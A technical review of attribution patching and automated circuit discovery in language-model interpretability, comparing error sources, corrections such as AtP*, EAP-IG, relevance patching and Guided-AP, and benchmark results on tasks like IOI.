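Saturation and cancellation describe particular failures. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, looked for the main source of error in general. They write the error as the terms that the estimate drops:

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \Phi(\delta)$$

The first term is the curvature of the metric along the direction of the patch, and $\Phi$ is a remainder that is usually smaller. The curvature includes the effects of every nonlinearity between the component and the output, such as later softmaxes, normalisation steps and MLP blocks. Zhang and Wang conclude that these downstream nonlinearities cause most of the error, and that the nonlinearity at the component itself causes little.

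The main evidence is a comparison between the curvature of the whole network and the local curvature of a neuron's activation function. Across three model families, the network curvature was 2 to 66 times the local value, and the correlation between them was 0.04. Correcting the estimates with the local curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

This comparison may overstate the case for neurons. Let $z$ be a neuron's input, $g$ its activation function and $u = g(z)$ its output. If $m(u)$ is the metric as a function of that output, the chain rule gives

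$$\frac{d^2 m}{dz^2} = m'(u)\,g''(z) + m''(u)\,g'(z)^2$$

Only the second term comes from curvature in the rest of the network. The first is the local curvature $g''(z)$ times $m'(u)$, the sensitivity of the output to that neuron. Zhang and Wang use $g''(z)$ alone as their local measure. Because sensitivity can vary a lot between neurons, leaving it out could weaken the correlation even if later layers were linear.

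Their own error rates also suggest that the activation function is a source of error. The median error was 33% to 35% when they patched neurons before the activation function, but only 4% to 6% when they patched them after it. The two patches have the same true effect and pass through the same later layers, so most of the error in the first case must come from the activation function.

The diagnosis is better supported for attention heads. A head's output passes only through a linear map before joining the residual stream, so any error must arise later.

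Zhang and Wang give the example of L4H11 (head 11 in layer 4), part of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. Over 50 prompts, exact patching gave it an effect of 0.765, the 7th largest of the 144 heads, while attribution patching gave 0.174 and ranked it 27th. A researcher who used attribution patching to select the top 26 heads, the size of Wang and colleagues' circuit, would have missed L4H11 but found the other 25 of the 26 heads with the largest true effects. A list with 96% overlap can therefore omit one of the most important heads.

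According to Zhang and Wang, attribution patching tends to underestimate heads with large clean activations, because swapping the names produces a large patch in those heads. Patch size matters because, in the expansion, doubling the patch $\delta$ doubles the estimate but quadruples the curvature term that the estimate leaves out.

Depth may also matter. In GPT-2 small, a measure of how quickly the curvature changes along the patch fell from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last. This fits Nanda's expectation that the method would work best near the end of a model, where fewer nonlinear steps remain. Gemma-2-2B, a newer model from Google, didn't show this trend, so the pattern may not be general.

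Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components in GPT-2 accounted for 80% of attribution patching's total error. On a single prompt, many components' errors had the same sign. A component's error also tended to recur on other prompts for the same task, so adding prompts won't reliably remove it. Checking only the largest estimates may miss it too, because the size of a component's effect doesn't reliably indicate the size of its error.

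The shortlist can work well despite this. In Gemma-2-9B, Zhang and colleagues made a limited number of exact measurements, choosing the neurons with the largest estimates in each layer. This recovered nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest true effects, from layers of 14,336 neurons. Finding the top few neurons is much easier than estimating every effect accurately.

### Small components and whole layers

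The accuracy of the estimate depends strongly on what a researcher patches. The table gives the median errors that Zhang and Wang measured, mostly on factual prompts in which they replaced one token at random.

| What they patched | Median error | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head outputs | 4% to 7% | GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Gemma-2-2B |
| Neurons after the activation function | 4% to 6% | Pythia-410M, Pythia-2.8B |
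| Neurons before the activation function | 33% to 35% | GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-2.8B |
| Residual stream | 42% to 45% | GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M |
| MLP layer output | 46% | Qwen2.5-1.5B |

Estimated effects correlated with exact effects even more strongly for features from a sparse dictionary than for heads. At two layers of GPT-2 small, the correlation was above 0.999.

The median is reassuring about a typical head, but most heads do little on any given task. For the five heads with the largest true effects, Zhang and Wang measured errors of 15% to 22% of the range of effects on IOI and 42% to 69% on factual recall. This gap may partly reflect the prompts, since the corruption was a name swap for IOI and a random token for factual recall.

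Attribution patching can still rank heads well when its estimates of their effects are far off. On factual recall in Gemma-2-2B, the estimates for the five most important heads were off by 52% on average, yet this task had the best overall ranking, with about 86% of all pairs of heads in the right order. The worst ranking was for IOI in Pythia-410M, with about two thirds of pairs in the right order. If the estimates are too small by a similar factor for every head, the shortlist stays the same, and verification then provides the correct effect sizes.

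Attribution patching can be less reliable for whole layers and the residual stream. Nanda found that it agreed poorly with exact patching for the residual stream and the first MLP block of GPT-2 small, but well for the other layer outputs. He suggests that the first MLP block acts as an extension of the token embeddings. There are only about 50,000 possible tokens, so the values between two embeddings may not mean anything, and a linear approximation between them is inaccurate. *RelP* (2025) tested a different propagation method on IOI in eight models and found that it agreed with exact patching better than attribution patching did, especially for the residual stream and for MLP outputs such as the first block's.

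Normalisation is a particular problem for large patches. Before each block, the model rescales the residual stream to a standard length. Suppose the clean stream is (1, 0) and a full patch changes it to (0, 1). The gradient of the rescaling step is zero along the stream's current direction, so the linear estimate is (1, 1), which adds the new content without removing the old. If the first direction gives a logit difference of 3.56 and the second gives −3.56, the estimate predicts a drop of 3.56, half of the true 7.12. This happens even at the last layer, where rescaling is the only nonlinear step left before the logits. A single head usually changes a small part of the stream, so the error from patching it is small.

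The estimate's accuracy for layers also varies between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested two models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. The correlation between estimated and exact layer effects was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 in π0.5, which was not statistically significant. For some changes to the input, the estimate was reasonable in early layers but increasingly too small in later ones, the opposite of what Nanda expected.

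The researchers could not tell from the gradient calculation alone which of the two models they could trust. They had to run exact patching to find out, which is often practical for whole layers. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so testing each one takes 48 patched runs per prompt pair. Kramár and colleagues recommend ordinary activation patching for layers and groups of layers, and gradient estimates for heads and neurons.

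## Corrections to attribution patching and what they cost

A correction to attribution patching is only useful if it takes less compute than the exact test it replaces. For each prompt pair, the plain estimate takes the equivalent of four forward passes, while exact patching takes one forward pass per component. A correction could therefore use many times the compute of the plain estimate and still save compute overall. Some corrections use much less compute than exact patching, but others take longer.

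### Recomputing attention and dropping gradients

AtP\*, the corrected version from Kramár and colleagues, makes one change for saturation and another for cancellation. The first applies to queries and keys. Instead of taking a gradient through the softmax, it computes the patched attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only from the weights onwards:

$$\hat{I}(n) = \big(A_{\text{patched}} - A_{\text{clean}}\big)^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A}$$

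Here $A$ is the vector of attention weights. In the earlier example, a token's score fell from 8 to −2 and its weight fell by 0.88. If the logit difference changes by 2 per unit of attention weight, the corrected estimate is −1.76 instead of −0.0067. Correcting all queries and keys together takes less compute than two forward passes.

The QK fix corrects only the estimates for the queries and keys themselves. If an earlier head acts by changing a later head's query, as the S-inhibition heads do in IOI, the earlier head's gradient still passes through the saturated softmax, so its estimate is still too small.

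For cancellation, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer to zero. This blocks the indirect routes through the layer. GradDrop, as they call it, combines the absolute values of the resulting estimates:

$$\hat{c}(n) = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big|\hat{I}_{\ell}(n)\big|$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $\hat{I}_\ell$ is the estimate with layer $\ell$ dropped. The divisor is $L-1$ because dropping the component's own layer always gives zero.

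The earlier component has a direct effect of +1.00, a true total effect of 0.05 and a plain estimate of 0.0025. If its indirect effect passes through one later layer of a 12-layer model, dropping that layer gives an estimate of 1.00, and dropping each of the ten unrelated layers gives 0.0025. The combined estimate is the average of these 11 values, 1.025/11, or about 0.093. This is nearly twice the true effect, but it moves the component up the list for verification.

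GradDrop adds 12 backward passes for a 12-layer model, or about half as many if researchers reuse intermediate results. In a 12-billion-parameter model, the softmax fix produced most of the improvement for attention components, while GradDrop corrected the worst false negatives among neurons. Averaging over prompts already reduces cancellation, so Kramár and colleagues recommend the full AtP\* only for single prompt pairs. For many prompts, they recommend the softmax fix alone for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons.

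Zhang and Wang reimplemented AtP\* on Pythia-410M and found modest gains. Error fell from 4.4% to 2.9% for attention heads and from 35.2% to 33.8% for neurons before the activation function. These results are weak evidence against AtP\* because Zhang and Wang describe GradDrop as suppressing gradients from components whose activation region changes, which isn't the layer-by-layer procedure above. They also scored the size of the estimates, whereas AtP\* is meant to rank components.

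### Averaging gradients along a path

Integrated gradients replaces the single gradient with an average over the whole change in the activation. For one component, with everything else held at its clean value, this gives the exact effect:

$$f(a+\delta) - f(a) = \int_0^1 \nabla f(a + t\delta)^\top \delta \; dt$$

Researchers approximate the integral with a few gradients. In the attention example, the true change is −0.88. Five gradients taken at the clean end of each interval give an estimate of −0.75, while five taken at the midpoints give −0.89. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses midpoints because the error then shrinks with the square of the number of steps, without extra computation.

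The compute required depends on whether components move along the path separately or together. Moving each head separately requires separate gradients for each one. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so ten steps take 10,240 forward and backward passes per prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate that this takes about 25 GPU-days per task. Exact patching of the same heads takes 1,024 forward passes per prompt, about a thirtieth of the arithmetic. Moving heads separately is therefore useful for studying approximation error but not for saving compute.

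The all-at-once form is much cheaper. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced it as edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG. It blends the token embeddings of the two prompts in several proportions, runs the model on each blend and averages the gradients. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives the version for single components:

$$\hat{I}(n) = \big(n(x') - n(x)\big)^\top \, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial n}$$

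where $x$ and $x'$ are the clean and corrupted prompts, $z$ and $z'$ are their embeddings, and the recommended number of steps $m$ is 5. In theory this takes $m$ times as long as plain attribution patching. For all the connections in GPT-2 small on 100 examples, Zhang and Wang measured 4.9 seconds against 1.6.

The blends help with saturation because a head whose attention is saturated on the clean prompt may be sensitive to small changes on a blend. They also allow metrics such as KL divergence, which measures how far the output probabilities are from the clean ones. KL divergence is at its minimum on the clean prompt, so its gradient there is zero and plain attribution patching would give every component a score of zero. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that EAP-IG still needs a corrupted prompt aligned with the clean one.

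Since all components move together, EAP-IG no longer estimates the effect of patching one of them alone. Take the earlier pair of heads, either of which can supply a logit difference of 3, and suppose their strengths $a$ and $b$ fall from 1 to 0 between the prompts:

$$LD = 3\,\big(1 - (1-a)(1-b)\big)$$

Patching one head alone has no effect. Along the joint path, both heads weaken together, and each matters more as the other weakens. Each head gets a score of −1.5, the same as it gets from random subsets with $p = 0.5$.

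Mueller and colleagues compared circuits built from these scores in eleven combinations of model and task. EAP-IG scored better than plain attribution patching on the area under the faithfulness curve in all eleven. A version that interpolates each layer's activations separately takes more compute, but it beat the version that interpolates the embeddings in only one combination.

A larger area can mean that a circuit exaggerates the behaviour. When Zhang and Wang repeated the comparison for IOI in Gemma-2-2B, the area rose from 1.28 to 3.29, but the distance from the full model also rose slightly, from 0.045 to 0.054 (lower is better).

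### Replacing gradients with relevance

*RelP* introduced relevance patching, which takes two forward passes and one backward pass, the same as attribution patching. The method replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that passes the output score backwards and divides it among each layer's inputs by fixed rules. Most of these rules amount to treating part of a nonlinear step as a constant. For normalisation, the constant is the length by which the model divides the residual stream.

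Holding the length constant corrects the error in the earlier example, where a patch turned the stream from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The ordinary gradient predicted only half of the true drop in the logit difference, but the constant-length version predicts it exactly. If a patch only makes the stream 10% longer, however, normalisation removes the change, so the ordinary gradient correctly predicts no effect and the constant-length version wrongly predicts a 10% increase. Kramár and colleagues analysed this trade-off in a toy model and concluded that holding the length constant helps when the patch turns the stream through a large angle and mostly hurts when the patch is small.

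On 100 IOI prompts, using relevance patching instead of attribution patching raised the correlation with exact patching from 0.006 to 0.956 for whole MLP outputs in GPT-2 large, and from 0.753 to 0.968 for the residual stream in GPT-2 small. The correlation fell from 0.979 to 0.962 for attention outputs in GPT-2 small, which attribution patching already estimated well. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, the correlation improved but reached only 0.55 to 0.62, so relevance patching isn't a dependable substitute for exact patching there.

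*RelP* also used no special rule for attention, so a saturated softmax still passes back a tiny gradient. The available rule treats attention weights as constants, which would give queries and keys no score. Researchers also have to choose rules for each architecture. In the small model Pythia-70M, the method found circuits of sparse dictionary features that were about as faithful as those from ten-step integrated gradients, using one backward pass instead of ten.

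### Adding the curvature term

Zhang and Wang keep the gradient and add the second-order term that attribution patching drops:

$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{HVP}} = \hat{\Delta} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

where $\hat{\Delta}$ is the plain estimate, $\delta$ the patch and $H$ the Hessian. They don't need to compute the whole Hessian, only its product with the patch, $H\delta$. To get this Hessian-vector product (HVP), they multiply the gradient by $\delta$, which gives a single number, and run another backward pass to differentiate that number.

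The same term gives a reliability score:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\hat{\Delta}|}$$

A score of 0.1 means the correction would change the estimate by 10%. Zhang and Wang suggest treating estimates with scores above 0.3 as suspect.

In the attention example, the plain estimate is −0.00335 and the curvature term is −0.01675. The reliability score is therefore about 5, which correctly flags the estimate as unreliable. But the corrected estimate is still only −0.02, while the true change is −0.88. A saturated curve has almost no slope or curvature, so neither shows how steep the curve becomes further along.

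For large patches, Zhang and Wang divide the change into $K$ equal steps and compute the gradient and curvature again at the start of each:

$$\hat{\Delta}_{K} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\nabla f(a_{k-1})^\top \frac{\delta}{K} + \frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^\top H(a_{k-1})\,\delta\right], \qquad a_{k-1} = a + \tfrac{k-1}{K}\,\delta$$

Their bound on the remaining error shrinks as $1/K^2$. With five steps, the attention example gives about −0.95, an 8% overestimate. This takes ten backward passes, twice as many as the five midpoint gradients that gave −0.89.

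The table shows the error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of effects.

| Model and task | Plain estimate | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.82% | 56.97% | 56.93% |

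In Pythia-410M, one step more than doubled the error, because the patches were so large that the curvature at the starting point was a poor guide to the rest of the path. It also made the ranking of the top five heads less accurate, lowering the ranking score from a perfect 1.00 to 0.70.

The correction did help with L4H11, the GPT-2 head that attribution patching had ranked 27th instead of 7th. One step of the correction raised the head's estimated effect from 0.174 to 0.404, still below the true value of 0.765, and moved it up to 12th. A list of the top 26 heads then included all the right ones.

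Factual recall barely improved, and curvature may not be the only reason. Per-head integrated gradients should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows, but in Pythia-410M on IOI its error was 17.26% with ten steps and 18.47% with 35. Some of the measured error may come from a mismatch between the calculation and the exact test, which more steps would not remove.

The reliability score is a rough filter. Zhang and Wang tested it on 3,600 estimates in Pythia-410M, looking for relative errors above 50%. The 0.3 threshold caught 89% of these errors but flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged estimates had errors that large. The score can also be low when the error is large. If an attention score falls from 0 to −8, the curvature at the start is zero, so $\tilde{R}$ is zero, yet the plain estimate of the resulting change is −2 and the true change is −0.5.

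Zhang and Wang propose computing the score for every component and correcting only the flagged ones. The score already includes the one-step correction, so applying that correction to every component takes no further compute. Flagging can only save compute on later work, such as extra steps or exact tests.

It is also unclear how cheaply anyone can compute the correction for all components. Zhang and Wang describe one joint product that covers every head in two backward passes per prompt. For head $i$, though, a joint product gives

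$$\delta_i^\top \sum_j H_{ij}\,\delta_j$$

which includes interactions with every other head that changes. The correction for patching head $i$ alone is $\delta_i^\top H_{ii}\,\delta_i$, which in general requires a separate product for each head. They make the same objection to EAP-IG, that it mixes in interactions.

### Learning from a few exact tests

Zhang and colleagues timed these corrections against exact patching. On one model, a Hessian-vector product took about as long as 15 exact tests of single components. The next table gives their results for IOI in Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer. The error is the total absolute error divided by the total absolute effect. The second-order and integrated-gradient methods corrected only the 256 neurons with the largest estimates.

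| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Attribution patching, then exact tests of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| AtP\*, then exact tests of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 3.5 |
| One second-order step | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| Five second-order steps | 1.31% | 169.2 |
| Integrated gradients, one neuron at a time, 8 points | 1.31% | 147.1 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 |
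| Exact patching of every neuron | 0% | 125.2 |

Correcting 256 neurons with five second-order steps took longer than testing all 14,336 exactly. When a researcher doubts the estimate for a particular neuron, patching that neuron is faster and more accurate than correcting the estimate.

Guided-AP, which Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, uses exact tests of some components to correct its estimates for the rest. On a single prompt, it runs 256 tests per layer. It uses 64 of them on a pilot sample drawn evenly from eight groups of neurons, sorted by the size of their estimates. For each neuron in the sample, it subtracts the estimate from the true effect, and it adds the median of these errors to the estimate for every untested neuron. It uses the other 192 tests on the neurons with the largest estimates.

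The correction works because many errors on a prompt have the same sign. If five sampled errors are −0.01, −0.02, −0.02, −0.03 and −0.40, the method shifts the remaining estimates by the median, −0.02. The mean would be −0.096, mostly because of the one neuron with an error of −0.40.

Zhang and colleagues compared Guided-AP with spending the same time on exact tests of the largest estimates. Guided-AP's error was 17% to 26% lower in Gemma-2-9B, 11% to 24% lower in Qwen3-14B, and 14% to 18% lower in Qwen3-32B, where 256 tests cover 1% of a layer's neurons. The absolute gains are small because the errors were already small. On IOI in Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP reached 1% error in 2.1 seconds per layer, compared with 16.4 seconds for exact tests alone. Exact tests alone reached 1% sooner on subject-verb agreement, and Guided-AP didn't reach it on factual recall.

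A second version uses 1,600 exact tests spread over 50 earlier prompts to estimate each head's typical error, then corrects that head's average effect over new prompts without running exact tests on them. On factual recall in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, this lowered the error of the averages by 75% to 79%, although the tests covered only 13% to 18% of heads.

On IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, the same procedure raised the error by 52%. One likely reason is that the procedure tests a head on prompts where the head's estimated effect is large, and the errors on those prompts may not be typical. Where the correction helped, the researchers project that it would take 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much computation as learning the correction used.

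Lower error didn't lead to finding more of the important components. Within a prompt, Guided-AP and exact testing alone both found nearly all of the ten largest effects, so there was little room to improve. For averages over prompts, neither the exact-test correction nor a variant that learns from curvature was shown to improve recall.

Zhang and colleagues also used learned errors to choose which heads to test on new prompts. In some IOI settings with the smallest budget, this lowered recall by 3 to 7 percentage points. In one setting, the curvature variant cut the error by 11%, but recall fell from 99.2% to 97.0%.

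The within-prompt method is unlikely to find false negatives. It adds the same number to every untested estimate, which mostly preserves their order, and it chooses its 192 verification tests from the uncorrected estimates. To be found, a neuron with a large effect and a tiny estimate would have to be in the pilot sample, and the chance of that is 1 in 224 for Gemma-2-9B.

### Bounding the largest missed effect

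The diagnostic from Kramár and colleagues puts an upper limit on how large a missed effect could be, but it doesn't identify the false negatives. The researcher sets aside the components with the largest AtP\* estimates (1,024 in the paper's experiments) and patches random subsets of the rest. This gives the random-subset estimate $\hat{I}(n)$ described earlier for each remaining component.

The next step is a statistical test of the hypothesis that the component's true effect is at least some threshold $\theta$:

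$$t = \frac{\theta - |\hat{I}(n)|}{\sqrt{s_+^2/c_+ + s_-^2/c_-}}$$

Here $s_+$ and $s_-$ are the standard deviations of the measured effects with and without the component, and $c_+$ and $c_-$ are the numbers of runs. If $t$ is large enough, the researcher can reject the hypothesis. The bound is the smallest $\theta$ for which they can reject it for every remaining component.

Suppose the component that is hardest to rule out has an estimated effect of 0.02 and a standard error of 0.03. With many runs, the 99% bound is about 0.02 + 2.33 × 0.03, or 0.09. Quadrupling the number of runs would halve the standard error and lower the bound to about 0.055.

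Each run of the diagnostic can use a new prompt pair, so covering many prompts takes far less compute than verifying 1,024 components on every pair. In one example, the diagnostic's bound came close to the largest false negative after relatively few runs.

The test assumes that the averages are roughly normally distributed and that the components' effects are roughly additive. Interactions between components bias the estimate. Kramár and colleagues included each component with a probability $p$ of only 0.01 or 0.03, which keeps this bias small for most components, but interactions could hide a large effect if a component interacts with many others. The bound also applies to the signed average over prompts, so even a tight bound wouldn't rule out a component whose effects cancel across prompts.

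Most importantly, the bound covers only one component at a time. For the two heads that can each supply a logit difference of 3, the interaction at $p = 0.01$ shifts each estimate by only −0.03, so the search could have missed both even with a bound of 0.09. It could also have missed 100 components that each contribute 0.05. If their effects are additive, they total 5, which is more than the whole IOI logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small.

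## Automated circuit search and how far the methods agree

To turn a ranking of components into a circuit, a researcher has to decide how many to keep, whether to test them one at a time or together, and how to make sure that those that remain connect the prompt to the output. Most automated methods select the connections between components, called edges, because an edge identifies both the component that sends a signal and the one that uses it.

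The simplest rule averages each edge's score over the prompts and keeps the edges with the largest absolute averages. Some of these edges may be unable to affect the output because they lead into a head that has no outgoing edge in the circuit. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, therefore choose a target number of edges and then remove any such edges.

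### Three ways to search

GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges, so it has about $2^{32{,}000}$ possible circuits. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) describes the exact search for the smallest adequate circuit as an intractable combinatorial problem. All practical methods therefore approximate the search.

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), from Conmy and colleagues, removes edges greedily. It starts with the whole model and works backwards from the output:

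1. Replace one edge's activation with its value on the corrupted prompt, keeping all earlier removals in place.
2. Rerun the model and measure the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the reduced graph.
3. Remove the edge permanently if the divergence rises by less than a threshold $\tau$. Otherwise restore it.
4. Move on to the next edge, and stop after testing them all.

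If $G$ is the full model, $H$ the graph so far and $e$ the edge under test, ACDC removes $e$ when

$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on the "Greater-Than" task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. But each decision to keep or remove an edge depends on the previous ones, so the edges can't be tested in parallel, and in one of their experiments the order of testing changed the result. When either of two edges is enough on its own, ACDC removes the one it tests first.

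Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates every edge's effect from gradients and keeps the $k$ edges with the largest absolute estimates. A researcher can extract circuits of any size from the same estimates, whereas ACDC needs a new run for each threshold.

The third approach trains a mask, which gives each edge $e$ a value $z_e$ between 0 and 1. As Mueller and colleagues describe it, low values mean that training ablates the edge more often or more fully. The objective rewards both matching the full model and using few edges:

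$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, G_z) + \lambda \sum_e z_e$$

Here $G_z$ is the masked model and $\lambda$ is the penalty for keeping an edge. After training, the researcher converts the mask values to 0 or 1. Edge Pruning, which Bhaskar and colleagues published in 2024, uses this approach. Unlike the other two approaches, masking can account for many edges at once.

The table compares the compute each method needs for GPT-2 small with 100 prompt pairs. The value for masks is based on 1,000 training steps with batches of 32 prompts, and is only an illustration because the number of steps varies.

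| Method | Forward passes or equivalent | What determines the circuit's size |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | up to 3.2 million | the threshold $\tau$ for each removal |
| Edge attribution patching | 400 | the number $k$ of edges to keep |
| Learned mask | about 96,000 | the price $\lambda$ and the cutoff for rounding |

### What a cutoff leaves out

ACDC's threshold limits how much each removal can increase the divergence, but not the total increase. With $\tau = 0.01$, a hundred removals that each add 0.009 would all pass, raising the divergence from zero to 0.9. A mask with $\lambda = 0.01$ would also remove these edges, because keeping each one adds 0.01 to the penalty and lowers the divergence by only 0.009. A top-$k$ list leaves them out too if $k$ stronger edges exist. All three rules therefore favour a mechanism with a few strong edges over one with many weak ones.

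A fixed circuit size can also exclude a whole type of component. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Michael Li and Nishant Subramani ranked the 234 attention heads and MLP blocks of Gemma-2-2B by EAP-IG score. For two-digit addition, the top 10% contained on average 23.7 of the model's 26 MLP blocks and 0.3 attention heads. The top 20% contained 25.8 blocks and 21.2 heads. Because MLP blocks took up nearly all of the top 10%, a researcher who stopped there would conclude that addition hardly uses attention.

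Benchmark results also depend on how circuit size is counted. Mueller and colleagues count a whole head as all of its outgoing edges, so a circuit made of heads reaches the size limit much sooner than one made of edges. On IOI in GPT-2 small, attribution patching had a distance score from the full model of 0.38 when it selected whole components and 0.03 when it selected edges (lower is better).

### Recovering circuits that people found by hand

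Early comparisons treated hand-built circuits as the right answer. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2024), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared EAP with ACDC on IOI, Greater-Than and completing the documentation of a Python function. They scored each method by the area under its ROC curve, which is the probability that the method ranks a random edge from the hand-built circuit above a random edge outside it.

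EAP did better on IOI and Greater-Than, while ACDC did better on the Python task when it used KL divergence. EAP's better results were surprising because it only approximates the tests that ACDC runs. The approximation was also not very accurate on the Python task, where the model is small enough to patch every edge exactly. EAP's estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects and were typically about twice as large.

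Syed and colleagues found that running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges worked better than EAP alone. This avoids most of the compute ACDC would need on the full graph, but ACDC can't restore edges that EAP wrongly removed.

They also acknowledge that human-found circuits are imperfect. A method scored against these circuits loses points for finding a real edge that people missed, so this kind of test can't show whether automated search improves on manual work.

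### The benchmark and its leaders

MIB, the benchmark from Mueller and colleagues, scores circuits mainly by faithfulness. It covers IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and ARC, which contains school science questions in easy and challenge versions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. MIB includes a model-task pair only if the model answers at least 75% of the questions correctly.

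EAP-IG was the best of the original methods on average. On the distance measure, where lower is better, the mask method was close behind for IOI (0.03 against 0.02 in Qwen-2.5) but further behind on the colour questions (0.20 against 0.08). Plain EAP sometimes did better than EAP-IG, as on the ARC challenge questions in Llama-3.1, where it scored 0.18 against 0.22.

The benchmark also includes one model that the researchers trained to use a known circuit for IOI, so they could score each method's ranking of edges directly, with 0.5 as chance. An EAP-IG variant that interpolates activations scored 0.81, plain EAP 0.73 and exact patching only 0.28. Exact patching again used fewer examples, but that would normally move a score towards 0.5, so it probably doesn't explain a score below chance. Mueller and colleagues also suggest that testing each edge alone may explain the low score.

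*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* describes eight further methods that three teams entered in a 2025 competition based on the benchmark. One team averaged the scores from plain EAP, two versions of EAP-IG and Edge Pruning. They started Edge Pruning's mask training from EAP-IG scores so that it would converge faster. A second team kept EAP-IG's scores but changed how the circuit was built from them. They resampled the prompts and dropped edges whose scores changed sign across the samples, reserved a share of the circuit for edges with positive scores, and replaced greedy selection with integer programming. A third team scored whole paths from input to output.

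Each cell below gives the distance from the full model, where 0 is best, and then the area under the faithfulness curve, where higher is better.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Colour questions, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.03 / 1.20 | 0.15 / 0.26 | 0.07 / 0.85 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.02 / 1.63 | 0.08 / 1.16 |
| Averaged scores | 0.03 / 2.43 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.04 / 1.19 |
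| Improved selection | 0.02 / 1.89 | 0.01 / 1.71 | 0.08 / 1.04 |
| Path scores | 0.02 / 2.24 | 0.57 / 0.35 | not run / 0.45 |

As of November 2025, averaging scores led on area and improved selection generally led on distance, so the organisers declared no clear winner. The leading methods differ by only about 0.01 in distance on IOI, where random circuits score above 0.7. The gaps are wider elsewhere, as on the colour questions in Llama-3.1, where improved selection scored 0.45 and plain EAP scored 0.09. The organisers didn't compare compute, so the results don't show whether averaging four methods helps enough to justify running all four.

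Two circuits with different edges can get the same score on this benchmark, so researchers have to compare the circuits themselves to find out whether methods agree on the mechanism.

### One task, two circuits

Li and Subramani made this comparison in May 2026, using EAP-IG and the relevance method RelP. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, IOI, the colour questions and the two versions of ARC. The five models were Qwen3-4B and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B.

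They extracted a circuit from each of 1,000 examples per task by keeping the top 10% of units. The task's circuit consisted of the units that appeared in at least half of these example circuits. They did this once with attention heads and MLP blocks as the units and once with individual MLP neurons.

Overlap here is the Jaccard index, the number of units that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. For the same task, component-level circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an average overlap of 0.23. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. For two circuits of 24 components each, these overlaps correspond to about 9 and 17 shared components.

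The size limit explains part of this contrast. If a model has only 26 blocks, any two sets of 24 must share at least 22, which gives a Jaccard index of about 0.85 or more. EAP-IG circuits in the Gemma models are close to this case, and the ones for Boolean logic and IOI were identical. The contrast is much weaker in the Llama models, which have many more heads. There, the two methods' circuits overlapped by 0.15 to 0.45 on a given task, and EAP-IG circuits for different tasks overlapped by less than half on average.

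### Consistent or specific, but not both

Li and Subramani then asked whether the same units recur across examples. At the component level, the task's circuit covered a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit under EAP-IG and 78.4% under RelP. At the neuron level, the medians were 3.9% and 4.5%. When neurons had to appear in 85% of examples instead of half, almost none remained.

To test whether the shared units mattered, researchers set them to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. As a control, they removed a random set from outside the circuit, with the same number of units and the same mix of types. They defined necessity as the extra accuracy lost by removing the circuit instead of the random set, as a share of the original accuracy. They also calculated a specificity gap, which is the accuracy a task loses without its own circuit minus the average it loses without another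 task's circuit.

| Units and method | Necessity | Specificity gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Components, RelP | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 26.8 |

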